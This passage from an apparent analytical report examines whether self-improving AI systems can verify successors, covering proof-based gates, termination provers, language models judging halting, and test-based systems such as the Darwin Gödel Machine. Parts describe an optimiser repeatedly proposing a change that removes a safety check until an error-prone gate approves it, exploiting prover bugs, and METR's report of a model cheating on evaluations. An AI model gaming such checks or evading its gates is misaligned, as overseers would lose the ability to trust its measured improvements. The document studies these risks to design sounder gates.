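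*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements, and it sets the prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time it assigns a probability close to 1 to S having no contradiction up to a given length, even if that length grows much faster than the algorithm could check. It also learns to trust its own future probabilities. But the algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, so an agent deciding today whether to accept a successor cannot rely on them.

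Demski and colleagues sketched theorems about when agents that maximise expected utility would want to modify themselves. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, in a world that rewards only its outward behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already made all its later decisions and doesn't need to trust a later self.

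An agent that chooses one action at a time does need such trust, and may lack it. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that its other choice is green, green is worth $2.50 on average and red is worth $3.75. It therefore chooses red, possibly both times, although green twice would pay more. Such an agent could gain by changing how it makes decisions. The second theorem assumes that problems like this do not arise, and Demski and colleagues call that assumption bold and unjustifiable. Even where these theorems apply, they show only that an agent has no reason to change itself, not that it can recognise a better successor.

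Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose to avoid the obstacle with a time limit. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that obtains its own text, simulates itself for up to T steps, scores the result and writes a modified version. They argue that this program needs only "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps, but they don't define this trust or prove anything about it. If it only means that the successor scores well in the simulation, it is just another time-limited test.

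Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and conclude that its rewrites are globally optimal too. But this version accepts a change only after checking a proof of Schmidhuber's condition, so it depends on axioms just as a Gödel machine does. They accept that the version that relies on a limited simulation gives up global optimality.

### Building stronger proof systems

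A system may be able to build a stronger successor even if it cannot prove that successor sound. Let S0 be a sound proof system, and let P0 be a program that searches S0 for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. P0 runs forever, because a sound system contains no contradictions, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem S0 cannot prove this. If we add the axiom "S0 is consistent", the new system, S1, can prove it. S1 cannot prove that its own search program, P1, runs forever, but we can add "S1 is consistent" to obtain S2, which can.

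Each system gives us a partial halting detector. The detector runs a given program while searching for a proof that the program never halts, and it returns whichever answer it finds first. If it finds neither, it keeps searching and never answers. Here is how three of these detectors deal with the search programs:

| | Detector using S0 | Detector using S1 | Detector using S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P0, which searches S0** | no answer | runs forever | runs forever |
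| **P1, which searches S1** | no answer | no answer | runs forever |
| **P2, which searches S2** | no answer | no answer | no answer |

The builder only adds one axiom at a time and settles no halting questions itself, but each detector settles every case the previous one did, plus at least one more. The new detectors also recognise programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, which answers the objection that the D(T) series gained only running time.

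If S0 is sound, so are all the later systems, because every added axiom is true. If S0 is only consistent, a later system may be inconsistent. The earlier system that combined S with the false axiom "S is inconsistent" is consistent, but since it contains S, it can prove that it is inconsistent. Adding the true axiom that it is consistent would therefore create a contradiction. So the builder needs to start from a sound system, because repeating the step cannot make an unsound one sound.

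In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that adding an axiom of this kind also shortens the proofs of some theorems that the old system could already prove, and that no computable function limits how much shorter they can become. This may not help with the problems that people care about, but it shows that adding an axiom can do more than settle questions about the old system's consistency.

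### Turing's ordinal logics and Feferman's theorem

In his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing studied what happens when the process continues past every finite stage. We can combine the axioms of S0, S1, S2 and so on into one system, at a stage numbered ω (omega), the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. This system is sound but cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add another axiom to reach stage ω + 1, then ω + 2, and continue.

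To use the system at stage ω, we need a program that lists the stages below it. Many programs can do this, and the choice affects what the next stage can prove. Turing showed that for any program Q that runs forever, some version of stage ω + 1 proves that it does. The argument, in modern terms, uses a peculiar list:

1. For each n, check whether Q has halted within n steps. If it has not, list Sn. If it has, list the system at stage ω + 1 that comes from this very list. Kleene's theorem makes such a list possible.
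2. Since Q never halts, the list is simply S0, S1, S2 and so on, as it should be.
3. Now reason in the system at stage ω + 1, and suppose that Q halts. Stage ω would then contain stage ω + 1, including the axiom that stage ω is consistent. It would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. But stage ω + 1 has an axiom saying that stage ω is consistent. So Q never halts.

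This doesn't help us find out whether Q halts. If we do the same with a program that does halt, we get an inconsistent system, which also proves that the program runs forever. To know that the list is legitimate, we must already know that Q never halts. Turing thought that recognising a legitimate list required intuition, which a mechanical procedure could not replace.

Each of Turing's consistency axioms amounts to a claim that some program runs forever. Adding every true claim of this kind would still leave some truths of arithmetic unproved, including some true statements that a program halts on all inputs. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman instead added a stronger reflection principle, which states that if a system proves a property for each individual whole number, then every whole number has that property. He showed that repeating this step through suitable infinite stages makes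 every true statement of arithmetic provable.

No algorithm can find all these truths. Suppose a program could produce only legitimate lists, and enough of them for the resulting systems to identify every program that runs forever. We could then search all those systems in parallel and confirm which programs run forever, which would solve the halting problem. A program can follow one safe path a long way, past ω + ω and ω × ω. But the axioms along any path that a program can follow form another system that cannot prove its own consistency, so that path leaves out at least one further improvement.

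These results contradict Ewert's premise that only a more powerful detector can produce an accurate one. A builder that starts from a sound system and adds one axiom at a time produces an endless series of accurate detectors, each stronger than the last. Ewert was closer to the truth about verification, because a consistent proof system cannot prove the soundness of a successor that contains it. But anyone who relies on a system's proofs already assumes that the system is consistent, and adding that assumption as an axiom is enough to build a stronger system.

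## How often hard termination questions arise in practice

Any program that tries to decide halting must fail in infinitely many cases, but infinitely many cases can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. So Turing's theorem doesn't determine how often a gate would meet a program it cannot judge. That depends on which programs people and AI systems write, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

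### How a termination prover works

A termination prover is a tool that tries to prove either that a program stops on every input or that it runs forever on some input. In the arithmetical hierarchy, stopping on every input is a Pi-2 question, so in general it is harder than halting on a single input. Many particular cases are easy, however. Here is a loop with two whole numbers, x and y:

```
while x < y:
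    x = x + 2
    y = y + 1
```

Both x and y keep growing, but x grows faster, and the gap y − x shrinks by 1 on every pass. If x starts at 0 and y at 5, the gap goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the loop stops after five passes. The gap is a ranking function, which is a whole number calculated from the program's variables that is positive whenever the loop continues and falls by at least 1 on each pass. A whole number can't keep falling and stay positive, so the loop stops whatever x and y are at the start.

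A prover can find this function automatically. It starts with a general formula, ax + by + c, and searches for values of a, b and c. Each pass changes the formula's value by 2a + b, so 2a + b must be −1 or less. The value must also be positive whenever x is less than y, so a + b must be 0. Otherwise, some very large or very negative x would make the value negative. A constraint solver quickly finds that a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0 meet these conditions, which gives y − x.

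If the second line added 1 to x instead of 2, the gap would never change, and the loop would run forever whenever x started below y. A prover can show this by finding a recurrent set, a set of states that the program can reach and then never leaves. Here, the set is every state in which x is less than y.

Every loop of this kind that always stops has a ranking function, the number of passes left, but a formula for it can be hard to find. Consider a loop that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this loop stops for every starting number. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample, although the program is no longer than the one above.

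### Results from the software verification competition

The Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, has compared tools of this kind since 2012. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes its rules. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each program. In the termination category, it earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program always stops and 1 point for correctly reporting that it can run forever. It loses 16 points for a false report that a program can run forever and 32 for a false report that it always stops. A tool scores 0 if it gives no verdict, so guessing is usually worse than not answering.

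The termination category of SV-COMP (2026) contained 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always stop. A tool called PROTON won with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. The score gives equal weight to four groups of programs, the smallest with 34 programs and the largest with 1,630, so PROTON's 90% of the maximum score doesn't mean that it solved 90% of the programs.

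The results also depend heavily on the kind of code. On 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, which the competition scores separately, UAutomizer earned 201 of 257 points and PROTON earned 37. On 32 tasks from uthash, a C library for storing and looking up data, PROTON earned 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer earned none. One prover may therefore easily handle a program that another cannot, so a gate could run several provers.

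Still, the competition's programs are not a fair sample of all programs. Every task comes with its correct answer, so the organisers cannot include programs whose behaviour nobody has settled. This makes provers look better than they are. But some contributors write programs to test a particular algorithm, and these may be harder than everyday code.

Provers can also have bugs. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports that in a separate competition for termination provers, AProVE produced a faulty termination proof in one category, while MnM found 131 new proofs in another. A second program that checks each proof can catch such errors. SV-COMP requires such a check when a tool reports that a program can run forever, but not yet when it reports that a program always stops.

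### Language models as judges of termination

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition. The programs range from 45 to nearly 97,000 tokens and average about 6,000. About 66% of them always stop.

The study covered four models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and CWM, which Meta built for research on code) and one that does not, OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Companies have since released much stronger models.

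For each program, a model could answer "always stops", "can run forever" or "unknown". If it answered "can run forever", it also had to supply a witness, a graph of program steps with a cycle that the program could follow endlessly. UAutomizer then checked the witness. The scoring followed the competition's rules, so a correct "can run forever" answer without a valid witness scored no points.

The researchers collected 20 answers to each program from each model and scored them in two ways. One used a single answer chosen at random. The other used ten, and counted the verdict only if all the definite answers among them agreed. Otherwise the result was "unknown". The average scores were:

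| Model | One answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| **CWM** | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 225 | 2,895 |
| **GPT-4o** | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. In the 2025 competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so the two best models would have come second and third. This comparison does not account for computing resources. The competition limits each tool's processor time, while the models had to produce many answers on more expensive hardware.

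Requiring agreement helped every model, especially the weaker ones, because it turned many heavily penalized mistakes into "unknown". GPT-5's ten answers disagreed on only 3% of the programs, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. A model used this way is much like a partial halting detector, except that its definite answers are sometimes wrong.

The models were much worse at producing evidence. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, UAutomizer accepted its witness only 41% of the time. The rate was also about 41% for Claude, and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the problem was the content of its graphs. The official competition accepts a witness if any one of several checkers confirms it, so these rates might have been somewhat higher under that rule.

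Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever. For a loop that keeps adding 2 to x while x is even, the formula is "x is even". On 40 short programs, Claude gave the correct formula in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. On another 40 programs, which involved products and squares, it gave the correct formula in 77%. Some of the wrong formulas covered only part of the inputs that make the program run forever. But even a correct formula is not a proof, and the researchers could check the formulas only because people had already worked out the answers.

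GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops, arrays and recursion. It failed on 15% of the multithreaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at the same time. All the models did worse on longer programs.

Another problem with using these verdicts in a gate is that the models earned their 2 points for "always stops" without giving any evidence. PROTON may have the same weakness. According to Sultan and colleagues, it looks for a state that recurs in a loop and otherwise relies on "high-confidence" checks that the program terminates. Such checks can help a programmer find bugs, but they are not enough for a sound gate.

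An earlier test by Meta used easier programs. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced a model trained partly on records of how each line of a running Python program changes its variables. The paper's preliminary termination test, HaltEval-prelim, has 115 Python programs that stop and 115 that do not, all translated from C. The models that reason before answering were right on about 94% of first attempts.

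That figure comes from a small test in which half the programs run forever and the model only has to give a verdict. Suppose instead that 10 programs in 1,000 run forever, and that a model classifies 94% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 9 of those 10, but also about 59 of the 990 that stop, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be false.

### Almost all Turing machines

Mathematicians can also study typical programs by choosing them at random instead of collecting existing ones. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, for one kind of Turing machine, the halting problem is decidable for almost all machines, meaning that the share of n-state machines their method settles approaches 100% as n grows.

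Their machines have a tape that starts at a left edge and continues forever to the right. The head begins at the edge, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the run ends. If a machine's rules are chosen at random, then each time it enters a new state it follows a fresh random rule, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. A head that keeps moving this way will eventually fall off with probability 1. If the machine has enough states, this usually happens before it returns to an earlier state or reaches its halting state.

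A randomly chosen machine with a million states has a less than 1% chance of halting or repeating a state in its first 100 steps. A random walk of 100 steps has about a 92% chance of falling off the edge. So about nine in ten of these machines fall off the edge of the tape within 100 steps. A program can run each machine until it falls off or repeats a state, and give a verdict only if it falls off.

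This is a real theorem about the halting problem, but the programs it covers are useless. The proof also relies on the head falling off the edge of the tape, so it fails if the tape is endless in both directions. In 2007 Alexander Rybalov showed that, for any version of the Turing machine, no method can make the share of undecided machines shrink exponentially as the number of states grows.

For some programming languages, even the weaker result is false. Suppose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the computer ignores anything after the end of a program. Any digits can follow a 20-digit program, so one in 2^20 longer strings, or about one in a million, begins with it. Suppose also that some method is never wrong, and that the share of strings it settles approaches 100% as they get longer. To test whether a given program halts, we could add every possible ending to it and run the method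 on all the resulting strings in parallel. These strings make up a fixed share of the total, so the method would have to settle at least one of them. This would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

Whether it is easy to tell if "almost all programs" halt therefore depends on the programming language and on how we count programs. Neither way of counting reflects which programs programmers write, or which ones a language model trained on their work generates.

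### Busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver game, at the opposite extreme, is a search for the programs that are hardest to predict. In its usual form, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, a program's length is its number of states, and BB(n) is the number of steps in the longest finite run of any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

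In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the maximum, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will never stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the proof in 2024 and checked it with the proof assistant Coq.

Hard cases were extremely rare even among five-state Turing machines. There are about 17 trillion possible tables, but many differ only in ways that don't matter, which left about 181 million machines to consider. General methods for recognising loops and other patterns settled all but 13, and people eventually solved those with individual proofs. One of the 13, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps.

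With six states, they have not. A machine called Antihydra, which the collaboration found in 2024, in effect carries out this calculation:

1. Start with the number 8 and a count of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the count. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. If the count is below 0, halt.
4. Multiply the number by 3/2, round down and return to step 2.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and by then the count is 10. If coin tosses decided whether each later number was odd or even, the count would have only about a 0.5% chance of ever falling below 0. The chance shrinks as the count rises, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But the numbers are not random, and nobody knows how to prove that a long enough run of mostly odd numbers never occurs. As in the Collatz problem, the rule is simple, but no known method can determine its long-term behaviour. Mathematicians cannot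 determine BB(6) without settling this case.

Running a Turing machine and waiting can't be relied on to settle whether it halts. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it.

Antihydra is unsolved, but a new idea might solve it. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot settle whether the machine halts. Stefan O'Rear built one with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, much as P0 searches for one in S0. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZFC cannot prove that it does.

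A six-state machine has only 12 rules, so a gate cannot avoid hard cases just by limiting program length, unless the limit is so low that the programs can do almost nothing.

### Which programs would a self-improving system propose?

The competition results suggest that termination questions are often manageable in ordinary code, while the busy beaver results show that they can be intractable or worse even in tiny programs. How hard they are for self-improvement depends on whether the proposed changes are more like ordinary code or more like those tiny programs.

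The code in a proposed change is likely to be ordinary, because language models learned to program from ordinary code. Programmers usually write a loop to work through a list or repeat a calculation until it is accurate enough, and they have some idea why it will end. A gate can also reject a change that it can't analyze and wait for a clearer version, or it can impose a time limit, which turns the question into bounded halting. People find machines like Antihydra by searching for them, and few useful changes to an AI system would need one.

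But a self-improving system that searches for whatever passes a gate may find programs unlike any that people would write. Suppose the gate is a language model that wrongly approves 1% of the programs that can run forever. Suppose also that removing a safety check makes a program faster on common inputs but makes it run forever on a few rare ones. The speed gain could lead the system to keep proposing this change in different forms. If each form has an independent 1% chance of approval, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one is approved. A system that learns from the gate's decisions could succeed much sooner. The gate's 1% error rate on ordinary programs would then be a poor guide to the chance that a program that can run forever is eventually approved.

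A sound prover, by contrast, would reject every form of the change the optimiser tried, just as it would reject the self-referring candidate that defeats a complete gate. The optimiser could succeed only by proposing programs whose termination the prover can prove, which would push it back towards ordinary code. This depends on the prover having no bugs, since an optimiser might find and exploit a faulty proof like AProVE's. A separate proof checker would reduce that risk.

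So the worry about optimisers is much more serious for a gate that guesses than for one that proves. For a proving gate, the important uncertainty is how many good changes it would reject. These experiments can't settle that, because they used programs from a public collection rather than changes an optimiser had selected. They also don't cover changes to a model's weights, which are not loops that a prover can analyse in this way.

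A direct test would be to run several termination provers on every change that a self-rewriting system proposes to its own code, and record the share they cannot settle. If that share stayed roughly constant over thousands of rounds, the proposals would still resemble ordinary code. If it rose steadily, the search would be moving towards the hard cases. Researchers could also run the unsettled proposals under a time limit to see whether they perform better than the ones the provers approved. Rejecting the unsettled proposals would be a serious loss only if they do.

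For gates that rely on a language model, the most useful comparison is between the model's error rates on randomly chosen programs and on programs that an optimiser has selected because they pass the gate. Sultan and colleagues leave a simpler version of this experiment to future work, in which programs are rewritten to behave the same but be harder to judge. They cite evidence that renaming functions and variables makes no difference, but that evidence comes from HaltEval-prelim, and an optimiser could change far more than names.

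## Improvement judged by tests instead of proofs

Recent self-improving systems usually judge a change by running the changed system on a set of tasks and scoring it, rather than by relying on a prover or a model's opinion. This works even for changes that nobody could prove anything about, but a good score on some tasks doesn't guarantee good performance on others. Whether such a system can keep improving depends on what happens to the test's mistakes over many rounds.

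### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and some ordinary software that lets the model read, write and run code. The model's weights never change, so an agent can rewrite only the software. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

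1. Keep an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Pick a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
3. Have a separate model read the record of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on more.
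5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

The last step does not require any improvement. An agent that scores lower than its parent still joins the archive, and the score only affects its chance of having offspring. If an agent solves a share s of its tasks and has c working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)*

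An agent with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight also falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

The system deals with the halting problem by putting a strict time limit on every run. The instructions for the model that proposes improvements also forbid a common kind of endless loop, because it can leave an agent stuck.

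Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. They used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot sets smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also ran three restricted versions of the system for comparison:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting agent** | 20.0% | 14.0% |
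| **Full system** | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| **Best agent is always the parent** | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| **Starting agent writes every change** | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| **Only the latest working agent is kept** | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything built on it, and the system hardly improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only measured improvements would have rejected both and lost their descendants.

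Full self-improvement, where better agents also become better at rewriting themselves, contributed less. When the starting agent wrote every change, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Only the remaining 11 points suggest the kind of feedback effect Good had in mind. The comparison also slightly favours the full system, because its two-week run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for the version with a fixed rewriter. One likely reason for the higher cost is that about half of the full system's agents could edit code and so went on to longer tests, compared with a third of the agents in the other version.

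The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained tools for viewing and editing part of a file. They also learned to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

### How much of the gain was real

The Polyglot score of 38% comes from a test of only 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same agent on the full benchmark, it solved 30.7%. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%, so the measured gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark.

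Picking the highest scorer from many candidates should produce some loss of this kind. Suppose 40 agents each have an independent 30% chance of solving any given task. On a 50-task test, the highest scorer would very likely score above 40%, even though all 40 are equally good. Testing that agent again on new tasks removes this advantage.

The rest of the gain was not just luck, because it carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it was never tested on that benchmark during development. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, the improved software solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Most of its changes may have helped only the weaker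 model used in that run, OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Choosing better ancestors

An agent that scores well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that score well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that guide such systems with the best results each agent's descendants later achieved. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

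Wang and colleagues' system scores an agent by the share of attempted tasks that the agent and all its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tasks, and its two offspring pass 7 of 10 and 16 of 20. The family has passed 27 of 40, or 68%. Agent B passes 6 of 10, but its only offspring passes 3 of 10, which gives 45%. The system would favour A as a parent even though B's own score is higher. The family score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. In calculating it, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, so that the score would not include the success it was meant to predict.

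The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and reached 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% under the same limit of 800 task attempts. The difference is only two tasks, 34 against 32, so it is weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced a better final agent. Its advantage in computing time was clearer, as it used less than half as many processor hours.

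A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% after 8,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues then tested the starting and final agents on 207 new tasks from a related benchmark. The starting agent solved 72 (34.8%) and the final agent solved 83 (40.1%). The gain again carried over to new tasks but was smaller, though these tasks were also harder.

The number of rounds of improvement is hard to determine because the budget is measured in task attempts instead of generations. The system's rule for creating agents implies that the longer run produced roughly 220 agents. But they form a branching tree, so the best agent may have had only a few ancestors.

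### Accepting changes by statistical test

Neither system is designed to limit how often it accepts a change that scored well only by chance. A gate with such a limit has to account for the number of changes it will test, because a small chance of error on each one adds up.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Suppose the limit is 5%. The first proposal gets half of this allowance, or 2.5%, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the kth 1/(k(k + 1)). These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many proposals there are, so the total risk never exceeds 5%. For each proposal, the method runs the old and new systems on the same freshly chosen tasks. It accepts the change only if the probability of seeing at least as large a difference without a real improvement is within that proposal's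 share.

The statistical gate's guarantee is compatible with the proof by Moser and colleagues that no gate can keep its error rate below 1/3 on every proposal. Their result covers both kinds of error, while the statistical gate limits only wrong acceptances and may reject any number of good changes. Its guarantee also concerns the average score on tasks that the gate can run, whereas their proof uses a score that no program can compute.

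The difficulty is the amount of evidence. If the true gain is μ, the allowance for this proposal is α, and the acceptable chance of missing the gain is β, a simple version of the test is certain to have enough tasks when their number exceeds

*(2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²*

By this formula, a 90% chance of accepting a gain of 5 percentage points requires about 9,500 tasks for the first proposal and 18,000 for the fortieth. A gain of one point requires 25 times as many. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid for SWE-bench, running both systems on 9,500 tasks would cost about $110,000, five times as much as a single run of their full system. The formula is conservative, and more sensitive tests can require far fewer tasks, but small improvements will always be expensive to confirm.

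But skipping the confirmation can let through changes that aren't improvements. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a program calculated areas under curves, and each proposal changed how finely it divided the areas. When a gate adopted any change that did better on eight randomly chosen tasks, it accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of 40-round runs. This figure includes changes that made no difference, so it overstates the harm.

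Their trial with an image-recognition model was much shorter. The gate accepted one new version of the model and then rejected a second trained from it. This shows the procedure can work on a real model, but one accepted update is not enough to tell whether improvement lasts.

The guarantee assumes that no proposal can alter the test or the record of how much of the allowance remains. Similarly, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how the archive works or how the system selects parents. In both cases, people decide what counts as better, and the system improves only by that definition.

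### How a correct test can reward a worse system

A larger sample protects against luck, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of updates that raise a time-limited score while lowering the true one. Their construction works for any even number of tasks. With four, there are three programs, and each task has one right answer:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Time-limited score | True score |
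|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First program** | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| **After one update** | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| **After two updates** | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

"Fast" means the program gives the right answer within the time limit, and "slow" means it gives the right answer soon afterwards. The true score counts both, but the gate counts a slow answer as a failure. Each update makes one slow answer fast and replaces another slow answer with a wrong one, so the gate registers the gain but not the loss.

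Nobody in this example tries to deceive the gate, and the gate measures the time-limited score correctly. The searcher with fixed limits on time and proposals, which is sound and complete for that score, would accept both updates. Its guarantee applies to each comparison but does not prevent the true score from falling.

Retesting with a longer time limit reveals the losses. Suppose the original limit is one hour and the slow answers take 61 minutes. With a two-hour limit, the three programs score 4, 3 and 2, so the first is the best, and anyone who kept a copy can restore it. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. If every tenth accepted version gets a test ten times as long, the total time spent testing accepted versions at most doubles. They leave open how quickly losses could build up if the proposals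 adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

In this example, the updates harm only users who would have waited longer for an answer. If an answer is useless after an hour, the time-limited score is the right one and the last program is the best.

The possible loss is also limited, because every answer that counts towards the time-limited score counts towards the true score too. A program that solves 90% of the tasks in time must solve at least 90% of them overall. A measure is more dangerous if it can rise above true performance, as one did in a recent experiment with model training.

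### A training system that outgrew its own test

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues describe an Amazon system in which coding agents work out how to train a language model with 30 billion weights. In each round, eight agents start from the same human-checked setup. One repeats the standard training to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven try changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then reads the results and plans the next round.

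The agents measured progress with an internal test. They could also submit models to a public competition in solving logical puzzles, which scored them on a separate set. The results were:

| | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| **Round 1** | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| **Round 2** | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **Round 3** | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| **Round 4** | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the internal and competition scores rose together. In round 3, the agents concentrated on the model's weakest area, puzzles about equations, and raised its internal score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by 0.09, but the competition score rose by only 0.01. When an agent gave these puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the competition score did not. The next plan was therefore to look for changes that would help in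 the competition even if they lowered the internal score. The final model scored 0.86, one point below the best human entry, and ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

Shi and colleagues consider the change of plan a discovery, because the system stopped relying on its own measure. That is fair, but the system recovered because people had given it a second test and told it to prioritize that test. Rules that the agents couldn't change already gave the competition score priority and treated a gap between the two scores as a warning.

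The competition score could become misleading in the same way if the agents kept choosing whatever raised it. The last two gains were only 0.01 each, and all the results come from a single campaign that its developers reported and nobody has repeated. The experiment shows four rounds of improvement guided by tests, but it does not show a model building its own successor, because the trained model did not take over the research.

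### Errors in widely used tests

Even widely used benchmarks can reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that both the Darwin and the Huxley-Gödel Machines used. The audit examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other problems may be much lower, because the 138 were chosen for how often models failed them.

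A test that rejects every solution does little harm to a comparison between parent and offspring, because both lose the same point. A test does more harm if it rejects correct solutions but accepts one that happens to match some detail the task never mentioned. A self-improving system may then learn to guess what the test's author had in mind. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores without making them better programmers.

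Tests can also err in the other direction, when evaluator hacking earns an agent credit for work it has not done. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For this model the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

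METR didn't regard these figures as robust, and the higher one is not evidence that the model could do 270 hours of honest work. But a gate would need some rule for scoring the attempts. If it required a time horizon of 24 hours, the same behaviour would pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Whether mistakes accumulate

A test can misjudge many changes without stopping progress. Suppose that half of all proposals raise true performance by one point, the other half lower it by one point, and the test judges 70% of each kind correctly. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts about 35 good ones and 15 bad ones, for a net gain of 20 points. If the system keeps its old versions and later discovers a bad change, it can also go back to an earlier version and try a different change. Wu and colleagues point out that going back does not recover the time and money already spent.

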